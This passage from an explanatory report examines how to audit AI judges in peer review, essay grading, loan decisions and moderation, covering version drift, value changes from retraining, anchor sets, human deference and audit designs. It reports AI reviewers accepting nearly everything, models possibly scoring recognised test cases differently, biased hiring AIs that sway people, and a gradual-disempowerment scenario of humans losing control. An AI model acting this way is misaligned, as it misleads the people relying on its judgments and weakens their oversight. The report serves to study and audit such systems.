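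Even the success rate of appeals would be limited evidence of how well the AI moderates. Suppose the AI removes 1,000 posts, 100 people appeal and reviewers restore 40 of the posts. The 40% success rate doesn't measure how many of the other 900 removals were mistaken, or how many violations the AI left up. If the same AI also decides the appeals, a low success rate may only show that it is consistent. Separate rates for each rule would be more useful, provided that people decide the appeals. If reviewers restored 40% of the appealed posts removed for nudity and 5% of those removed for harassment, Meta would have reason to check whether its AI is too strict about nudity or just bad at recognising it.

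## Peer review: which merits come first

In autumn 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review as well as at least two human ones. The AI wrote all its reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar each. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

### How good the reviews are

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the conference's authors and reviewers. The survey received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six. The AI's biggest leads were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). It also led on suggestions for presentation (0.54) and research design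 (0.49). Human reviews were less likely to dwell on minor issues (0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) or to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The AI's lead was also larger among authors than among reviewers. Authors may resent a human review that can get their paper rejected, while the AI's reviews carried no score. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

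A test with planted flaws supports that complaint. Biswas and colleagues made 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted flaw. The system's final reviews identified 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. An earlier stage that looked specifically at significance had caught 53%, so the system detected some of these flaws but left them out of the final review. This is possibly because it checks its drafts for unsupported claims, and it is easier to prove that an equation is wrong than that a result is unimportant.

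*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter quality check. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer and 36% for its worst. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human reviewers.

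Between 82% and 86% of the AIs' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewers, but the AIs' correct criticisms tended to matter more. Each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this a handicap for the AIs, but the limit may have helped them by keeping out minor complaints.

### Reviewers that accept almost everything

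An AI can write useful comments and still be bad at deciding which papers to accept. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two AI conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Human reviewers had given nearly all the accepted ICLR papers an average score of at least 5 out of 10. GPT-5-mini gave 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in the sample a score of 5 or higher.

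At that threshold, GPT-5-mini clearly fails the quality check, partly because it is lenient. When Zhu and colleagues told it to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, the share of ICLR papers it scored at 8 fell from 50% to 7%. A conference could also raise the threshold, but the model gave almost every paper a 3, 5, 6 or 8, so there are few distinct thresholds to choose from.

Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, suggest that such leniency reflects the models' values. They had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts. Human reviewers had accepted about 67% of them, while four models accepted more than 98%. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about as many as people did, but all six models matched the human decisions very poorly.

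Verma and Landrum also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's values. All six emphasised concern for others and openness to change over tradition, security and personal success. Verma and Landrum argue that these values are misaligned with those behind peer review.

The study doesn't support that conclusion well. The models failed the quality check, so a lack of skill could explain their decisions without any difference in values. All six also had the same broad profile on the questionnaire, including the two that accepted about as many papers as people did, so the profile can't explain why the other four accepted nearly everything. Concern for others could just as easily make a reviewer strict, to protect readers from bad research. A better test would be whether a model's decisions change when the prompt raises the stated harm of publishing a flawed paper.

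### What people and models write about

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the reviewers' comments by topic:

| Topic | Human reviewers | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as a share of strengths | 29% | 17% |
| Clarity, as a share of strengths | 15% | 5% |
| Experimental rigour, as a share of strengths | 29% | 40% |
| Clarity, as a share of weaknesses | 24% | 5% |
| Technical implementation, as a share of weaknesses | 24% | 31% |

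People wrote more than the model about whether a paper was new and readable, and less about whether its experiments were thorough. In both sets of reviews, a lack of novelty made up less than 5% of the weaknesses.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the human reviewers did. The gap was 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15.0 for the larger GPT-5.4. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work from the paper's description), and GPT-4.1-mini exceeded the human share by the most, 13.1 points.

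In August 2026, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complained more often than people did that a paper hadn't compared its method with existing ones, and less often about computing costs.

In all the studies, models give a lot of weight to whether the experiments are complete. The evidence on clarity is less independent than it looks, because the papers by Zhu and Li share five authors and two conferences. Clarity was not among the main differences that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez reported for newer and larger models.

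The findings on computing costs seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues counted complaints about training costs as technical implementation, which the model criticised more than people did. The two studies differ in their categories, models and years, any of which could explain the conflict.

The models also differed in severity. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, while Llama-3.3-70B scored NeurIPS papers 2.4 points higher. In the August study, Gemini's median score was two points above those of GPT-5.4 and Claude, for both rejected and accepted papers.

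The topics a model stresses can't be inferred from how severely it scores papers. Gemini models tended to give generous scores, yet Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the closest to people in the topics it chose. Severity also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5-mini gave a score of 8 or higher to about 21% of the ICLR 2023 papers that Li and colleagues sampled, but to 50% of those in the earlier study.

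### From comments to weights

How often a reviewer mentions something may not reflect how much weight they give it. A reviewer might list typos in every review and never reject a paper for them. Shares of comments can also mislead when reviews differ in length, and most of the models wrote two to three times as much as people did. If a person makes five criticisms and an AI makes ten, and each includes one about clarity, then clarity makes up 20% of the person's criticisms but only 10% of the AI's.

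A factorial experiment could measure the weights. Researchers could prepare four versions of one paper, with clear or muddled writing and with or without a comparison to the best existing method. Suppose human reviewers deduct one point for muddled writing and one point for a missing comparison, while the AI deducts half a point for the writing and two points for the comparison. The AI would then give the missing comparison four times as much weight as the muddled writing. Biswas and colleagues have shown that it is feasible to make hundreds of altered papers, but they recorded only whether the AI mentioned each flaw, because their system gave no scores.

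Even a difference in weights could come from knowledge or skill rather than values. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models complain less about clarity because they can follow unclear writing. Such a model might care about readers as much as anyone but not realise that a paper will confuse them. Asking it to predict how hard people would find the paper would help show whether it had noticed the problem.

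Missing knowledge probably explains part of the gap on novelty. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds 20 related papers for each submission and has GPT-4.1 compare them with the submission's novelty claims. The system's conclusions about novelty matched human reviewers' 75% of the time on 182 ICLR submissions. Two human reviewers matched each other 63% of the time, and two earlier AI reviewing systems matched people about half the time.

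That result probably overstates the system's performance, because Afzal and colleagues based its instructions on reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 both summarised the human opinions and judged whether they matched. When the system disagreed with people, it was usually more favourable, so better information may not remove the difference in severity.

An AI may also be unfamiliar with a field's norms, which was the most common weakness that the scientists in the *Nature* study described. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert who rated this comment explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to release them. If GPT-5.2 lacked this information, supplying it should remove the objection. If it had this information and still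 objected, it would be giving openness more weight than the field does.

Another possibility is that the models just need better instructions. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) tested this with reviews from ICLR 2025. With an ordinary prompt, the AI explained its reasoning more fully than people did, but people more often questioned a paper's framing and asked questions that pointed towards improvements. For 600 papers, Yang and colleagues then told the AI to focus on what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem. This narrowed some of the gaps but mainly strengthened the AI's existing habits. The ordinary prompt's wording therefore can't easily explain all the differences, although a model might need more than instructions to recognise an important problem.

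### How much human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers disagree a lot too, so any comparison with an AI has to allow for that. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same proportion at random would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results.

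The 23% figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

Suppose an AI accepted as many papers as a NeurIPS committee but disagreed with it on 23% of submissions. A second human committee disagreed with the first about as often, so the rate alone would not be evidence for or against shared values. NeurIPS divided the reviewers of each paper at random, so neither committee should have systematically cared more about clarity than the other. An AI that cares less about clarity would consistently be more lenient than the committee toward badly written papers. An auditor should therefore look at which papers they disagree about. If they disagree on 200 papers, and 150 of those are rigorous but badly written papers that only the AI accepts, random disagreement is an unlikely explanation.

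The NeurIPS experiment also casts doubt on an apparent failure of the AI reviewers in the August study. A third of the study's papers were rejected, a third were accepted as posters and a third were chosen for talks, a greater honour. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, none scored the talks higher than the posters.

The comparison favours people, because the human scores helped decide which papers became talks. Human committees are also inconsistent about this choice. At NeurIPS, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists. So an AI's failure to match such a list is weak evidence that it can't recognise outstanding work.

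Some of this disagreement may remain no matter how carefully people review. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. In the *Nature* study, when two experts rated the same criticism as unimportant, marginal or important, they agreed only 60% of the time.

### When reviewers share one taste

Disagreement among reviewers has a benefit, because different people notice different things. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers could add to this variety. About 26% of the AIs' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and 82% of those were correct.

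But the AIs' criticisms were much more alike than people's were. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. In 21% of the pairs from two AIs, both reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people.

Review length accounts for part of this difference. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each make eight and share four, 4 of 64 match, or 6.25%, although they share half their criticisms in both cases. People averaged about nine criticisms per review and the AIs about four, which could make the gap look roughly twice as large as it is. After correcting for this, the AIs' criticisms would still overlap about three times as much as people's.

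Replacing one person on a panel with an AI reduces the variety of criticisms only slightly. One AI made 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and another human reviewer made 26%. Replacing the whole panel is riskier. Three AIs together commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time.

A field can lose good papers this way even if every AI review is as good as a human one. Suppose each human reviewer favours 40% of sound papers on unfashionable problems, and a conference accepts a paper when at least two of its three reviewers favour it. If the reviewers judge independently, such a paper has a 35% chance of getting into one conference and a 73% chance of getting into at least one of three.

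Now suppose that every conference uses three copies of an AI that also favours 40% of these papers. The copies always agree, so the first conference accepts 40%, slightly more than the human panel would. But the next two conferences reject the same 60%. After three attempts, 40% of the papers have been accepted instead of 73%. Job applicants can likewise face the same rejection from many employers that share a screening tool.

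Real models aren't identical copies, and human reviewers share some tastes, so the actual loss would be smaller. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms, not decisions to accept or reject, and models that make the same criticisms might still weigh them differently. Authors could narrow the field further by writing papers to suit the AI reviewer, as some respondents to the AAAI survey feared.

### Better judgement or a taste for what gets cited

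If an AI disagrees with human reviewers, later events might show which was right. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, December 2025) compared scores from freely available models with human scores and with what happened to the papers afterwards. When the models saw only a paper's title, keywords and abstract, their scores correlated with human scores at less than 0.16. When they saw the full text, their scores were far too generous, averaging between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, so applying human thresholds to them would have led to poor decisions.

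Yet some models' scores correlated more strongly with later citations than human scores did. Scores from the best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. Both correlations are weak, accounting for roughly 4% and 2% of the variation. The model was also slightly better than people at picking out papers that later ranked in the most cited 1% of their field, but another leading model, Qwen3-Next, was worse.

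One reading is that gpt-oss-120b is a better judge of research than the reviewers were. If so, its scores should also correlate with other signs of merit. Akella and colleagues looked at disruptiveness, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on. Human scores had a slight negative correlation with disruptiveness (−0.09), and the model's scores had a stronger one (−0.21). This fits the other reading, that the model favors work that builds on popular ideas and therefore gets cited.

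The results for novelty complicate that reading. Akella and colleagues measured how unusually each paper combines existing knowledge. Most of the models gave slightly higher scores to papers that were more novel by this measure, while human scores had a correlation of −0.10 with it. These correlations are small, and the models also tended to favour papers that scored high on a measure of conventionality. Human reviewers in the study by Zhu and colleagues praised novelty more often than GPT-5-mini did, but reviewers who praise novelty in their comments may not reward it in their scores.

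A third explanation is that the models' training data contained evidence of which papers had succeeded. A paper with five years of citations had been public for years by the time these models were trained, so the data may have included later articles that praised or built on it. The human reviewers had to judge it before those articles existed. Under this explanation, the models' advantage would come from extra information and not from better judgement or different values.

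Researchers could separate these explanations with papers published after a model's training data ended. They would ask the model to score each paper and, in a separate conversation, to forecast its citations. They would later check which papers were cited and which turned out to contain serious errors. If the model's scores predicted errors better than human scores did, even among papers with similar citation forecasts, it would be the better judge of soundness. If it gave higher scores to papers it expected to be highly cited, even when experts considered them no sounder or more important than the rest, it would have a preference for papers that get cited.

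## How a judge's values change after deployment

Suppose the bank audits its loan AI in January and finds no problem. By December the share of applicants who get a loan has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the approvals seem to favour salaried workers more than before. This could have happened in four ways:

- The supplier replaced the model with a new version.
- The bank changed the prompt or the scoring rubric, perhaps by adding a line about "financial stability".
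- The pool of applicants changed, as it does for employers when people start writing their CVs with AI.
- The loan officers, who see the AI's score before making the final decision, began to judge as it does.

The bank can narrow this down if it has kept some old applications. It asks the AI to judge them again, and asks officers to do the same without seeing the AI's scores:

| Cause | AI's decisions on old applications | Officers' decisions on old applications | Usual timing |
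|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Change | Stay the same | Sudden |
| New prompt or rubric | Change | Stay the same, unless officers use the new rubric too | Sudden, on a date the bank knows |
| New pool of applicants | Stay the same | Stay the same | Sudden or gradual |
| Officers adjust to the AI | Stay the same | Move towards the AI's | Gradual |

If the model and the prompt changed in the same week, the bank can run the old prompt on the new model to see how much of the change remains.

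A change in the applicant pool can look like a change in values even when neither judge has changed. For example, the AI may give less credit for the tenth year of steady income than for the second. If applicants now tend to have longer careers, a regression on this year's decisions will show a lower weight on income, even though the AI would still decide every old application as it did before.

### Five version changes in essay grading

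For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. On the Portuguese essays, which were graded out of 1,000, each model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3, scored these essays an average of 30 points higher than people did, while the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points lower. On the English essays, pairs of trained human graders differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models' severity varied by 15% to 33% of it.

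The 12 models included five pairs of older and newer versions. The table shows how each version change affected scores on the Portuguese essays. Agreement here means weighted kappa, which falls when two graders use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the essays alike.

| Version change | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
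| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, so users can't assume that newer versions are stricter.

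Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would drift while agreement stayed the same. The results refuted this for four of the five changes, and the Llama result was inconclusive. A school that tracked agreement would therefore have had a fair chance of noticing most of the changes, while one that tracked only correlation would have seen almost no sign of them. Agreement alone wouldn't have shown whether the new grader was harsher or more lenient.

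Sunkavalli also expected that adjusting for severity would change which models agreed best with people, but no change in the ranking was larger than chance could produce. Severity matters more when a score has a fixed consequence. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the original Nova Lite's scores.

Changing the rubric can shift a judge's severity as much as changing the model. When the models gave each Portuguese essay one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Some models became harsher and others more lenient. The largest shift between model versions, from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, was 0.74.

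All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts could come from the platform's software. The figures also cover only severity, which is one part of a judge's values, so they don't show whether Sonnet 4.6 gives grammar more weight relative to argument than Sonnet 4.5 did.

### When a new version changes the ranking

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for changes in ranking as well as severity. They had old and new versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals. They ran the models themselves, which rules out hidden changes by a platform.

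Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. It had almost stopped working as a judge, but anyone comparing only average scores would have mistaken this for leniency.

Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but it scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. If a funder had picked the top 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed 39% of its choices. That is 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice, so random variation in scoring explains little of the change.

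This could be a change in values or in skill. Zhang and Yang tried to rule out differences in knowledge by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same sheet of facts about each proposal. The gaps barely narrowed, but the sheets covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified, so one version could still have been better at finding the rest. Gemma 4 was much better than Gemma 3 at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so at least part of the change in its ranking probably comes from better skill. Zhang and Yang say that their data can't show which criteria gained or lost weight.

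### How retraining changes a model's values

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text, then shape its behaviour with further training, called post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through post-training, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion.

The models picked up most of their positions early, while learning from example answers. On immigration, one Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position, and most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on machine-written tasks instead, it became more supportive of immigration. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed these positions little, because both answers in a pair tended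 to take the same position.

Bhatia and colleagues found that scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall after training on the example answers. A supplier that checked only those tests before releasing a new version could have missed the change in that version's positions.

Developers can also exaggerate an imbalance in their data without meaning to. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. The effect was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

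Undoing a preference was sometimes difficult. More training on example answers, split evenly between the groups, brought the models back to about equal agreement with each. But a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers barely changed their preferences. Smaller models also acquired a larger model's preferences by learning from its work on tasks that contained no opinion questions. A supplier that builds a cheaper version this way may unintentionally pass on the larger model's values.

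Both studies measured opinions in small models, and the results may not carry over to how a large model weighs income against repayment history. They do show that ordinary retraining can change what a model favours.

### Monitoring a judge with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of cases that a judge rescores at intervals. Since the cases never change, a new pool of applicants can't affect the results.

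When a company uses an AI judge to monitor another AI product, a fall in scores may mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become harsher. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a system that distinguishes the two by regularly giving the current judge a set of old items that people have already scored. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the system was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. The bank could use the same approach to find out whether its AI or its applicants had changed, but not whether a new model or a new prompt was responsible.

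The number of anchors depends on how small a shift the bank or school wants to detect. For a change in average score, it needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

cases. Here δ is the smallest shift worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores when the same cases go through both versions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. To detect a 50-point shift when σ is 100, a school needs 7.84 × 4, or about 32 essays. Halving the shift to 25 points would quadruple the number to about 125.

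Sunkavalli tested a set of only 20 essays, averaging each model's score over three attempts. The set detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. With σ at 100, the formula gives about 63 points as the smallest shift that 20 essays can reliably reveal. The set also caught the 45-point shift, presumably because that change affected essays more evenly; σ ranged from 47 to 104 across the five pairs. The 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100 essays, which would have detected it 99% of the time. This test was not part of the original plan, so the figures need to be confirmed on other essays.

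Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a bank runs 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Li found that retesting after every new score, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Li's system uses a running total of evidence to keep the overall risk of a false alarm below a set limit, however often someone checks.

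An anchor set can also overstate or understate a change. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but only 0.11 harsher on the wider pool of proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the change was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool. If a bank's anchors show that its AI has changed, the bank should therefore measure the change on recent applications before correcting for it.

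### Why a change in weights needs chosen cases

Random anchors work well for severity because a harsher judge takes points off nearly everyone. A change in weights raises some scores and lowers others, so the average may not move. Suppose a new version of the loan AI swaps the old version's weights of 4 for steady income and 2 for clean repayment. The pass mark is still 36:

| Applicant | Old version | New version |
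|---|---|---|
| Nurse (8 years of income, 3 of repayment) | 38, approved | 28, refused |
| Translator (3 years of income, 8 of repayment) | 28, refused | 38, approved |
| Average score | 33 | 33 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |

The average and the approval rate are the same, although both decisions have changed. The bank would see the problem if it examined applicants like the nurse separately from applicants like the translator.

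A random set may contain few applicants who are strong on one cue and weak on the other, because the two cues tend to occur together. An applicant with six years of each gets 36 points from both versions, so testing that applicant doesn't reveal the change in weights. The bank can instead choose or invent applicants with uneven cues. To learn which of many cues changed weight, it would need to vary them one at a time or repeat a factorial experiment with each new version.

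The bank should also keep its anchors private, because a judge may score a case it recognises differently from a new one. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the research proposals that Zhang and Yang used, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5.

### When people adjust to the AI

If only the AI scores the anchors, they can't reveal changes in the officers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) showed how an accuracy check can miss such a change. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some used AI tools to explore the evidence without getting a recommendation.

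All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. In two of the three groups that got recommendations, this threshold fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

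The participants judged word puzzles with the AI present throughout, so we don't know whether their lower threshold would have lasted without it.

An experiment on hiring found a larger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AIs, some of which favoured particular races. HR Dive reports that people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). They may not have adopted its values, though. Some may have mistakenly believed that it had spotted a real difference between the candidates.

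*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a small experiment with about 41 people in each group, suggests that the reasons an AI gives can also influence people's moral judgments.

### Losing the independent human standard

Once officers adjust to the AI, the bank can no longer use one to check the other. Suppose officers working alone agree with the AI on 80% of applications, and two years later, officers who see its score first agree with it on 95%. The AI may have moved closer to the officers' standards, or the officers may be deferring to the AI, and the bank can't tell which from the agreement rate.

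The problem grows if the bank trains its next AI on those decisions, because the new system learns partly from the old one. A 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot, cited in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), found that even small biases can grow when people and AI influence each other.

If the AI decides alone, the bank gets no new human decisions. It still has the officers' old decisions on the anchors, but these can't show how officers would treat a kind of work that has since become common or apply a new policy. The bank can ask officers to judge some current applications without the AI. But officers who have worked with it for years may have adopted its standards, and newer staff may never have decided a loan without it. The best time to start collecting separate human decisions is therefore before the AI is deployed.

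### When people no longer staff an institution

Replacing loan officers with an AI also removes people who might object to the bank's policy. Suppose the bank tells its officers to refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year. An officer may make an exception for a man who missed a payment because he was in hospital, or complain to her manager until the rule changes. An AI that follows the rule exactly will refuse him, and a check against written policy will count the refusal as correct.

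In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. For example, officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Governments that depend on taxes from workers also have a reason to keep those workers educated and productive.

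As AI takes over this work, institutions may have less need to satisfy people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up, since companies and states that insist on human decisions may lose to those that don't. The effects could also spread, for example if companies that profit from AI use their money to influence regulation. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, without any AI trying to seize power.

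*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects different values. The values reflected in the work could therefore begin to change without people losing their jobs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main objection, which is that people can keep control without doing the work themselves. If AI systems do what their owners want, people will still own the companies and hold public office, and truthful AI advisers can warn them when things are going wrong. Handing decisions to AI could even be an improvement, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. The essay accepts that most people could lose power to a small group of owners and officials, but argues that it is much less plausible that everyone would, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

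This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring for the man who was in hospital, because he doesn't own the bank and an AI that serves its owners perfectly may still refuse him. But the discretion that could have helped him also lets officers favour their friends or act on prejudice, so removing it will help some applicants and hurt others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the different objection that gradual scenarios like this one include only the forces that make the problem worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that have redirected earlier technologies. For instance, refused borrowers could protest, and voters could demand that a person review every refusal.

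Both objections depend on people noticing the change. That is easy when an AI starts refusing everyone who has been ill, but much harder when the extra income needed to make up for a missed year of repayment shifts by a few months' worth with each new version.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is still a prediction. Researchers could test a small part of it by comparing how often human and AI loan officers depart from the same harsh policy, and which applicants benefit when they do.

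## Which audit designs detect which differences

The income-heavy and repayment-heavy judges, with weights of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, are equally accurate. Testing them on a million past loans would only make a bank more certain that their accuracy is equal.

An audit can tell the judges apart with two invented applicants, one strong on income (2,0) and the other strong on repayment (0,2). The judges choose different applicants for the same loan.

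The bank could measure the tradeoff rates with a few more pairs. It could offer each judge a choice between (1,0) and (0,x) and raise x until the judge switches to the second applicant. The income-heavy judge switches when x passes 3, and the repayment-heavy judge when x passes one third. If the judges are inconsistent, the bank needs to repeat each choice several times.

### The designs side by side

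The table shows which differences each audit design can detect between an AI judge and the people it replaces. "Variety" means how much judges differ from one another, which can fall when one AI replaces many people. "Partly" means the design gives only a clue, or works only with well-chosen cases or extra data.

| Design | Weights | Thresholds | Groups | Reasons | Variety | Change over time | What the auditor needs | Cost |
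|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or agreement check | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Outcomes or human decisions | Low |
| Equivalence test | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Several human ratings of each case | Low to medium |
| Selection rates by group | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Decisions and group membership for thousands of people | Low if records exist |
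| Matched-pair test | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Permission to query the AI | Low |
| Factorial experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Permission to query the AI, and staff time | Medium |
| Policy capturing on live cases | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Decisions and cues for several hundred cases | Low to medium |
| Blind review of disagreements | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Both judges' decisions on the same cases, and expert reviewers | Medium |
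| Random assignment with follow-up | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Control over live decisions, and months or years | High |
| Audit of reasons | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | The judge's written reasons | Low to medium |
| Inspection of internals | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | The model's own files, human labels and specialists | High |
| Anchor set | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | A private set of fixed cases | Low |

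An accuracy check can provide some evidence of a difference in thresholds if it counts wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals separately. An anchor set can reveal a change in weights only if it includes applicants who are strong in some areas and weak in others, such as the nurse and the translator. The anchor set can also show a loss of variety if several AIs judge the same cases and refuse the same people.

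A factorial experiment measures weights most cleanly, and its main drawback is the staff time it takes. If each loan officer judges 32 invented applicants twice, at three minutes per judgment, the experiment takes about three hours per officer. Policy capturing on live cases takes less of the officers' time but is less precise.

None of these designs separates a difference in values from a difference in beliefs unless the auditor also collects each judge's estimates of risk.

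### Counting only the decisions that change

A matched-pair test produces two decisions on each case, and in most cases the two will match. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the decision changed.

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 applications through its AI twice, once describing the applicant as employed and once as self-employed, with the same income. The AI makes the same decision both times on 900 of them. It approves 65 applicants only as employees and 35 only as self-employed. If employment status carried no weight, the 100 changes should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is

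(65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the AI very probably favours employees. The approval rates differ by 3 percentage points (51.5% and 48.5%).

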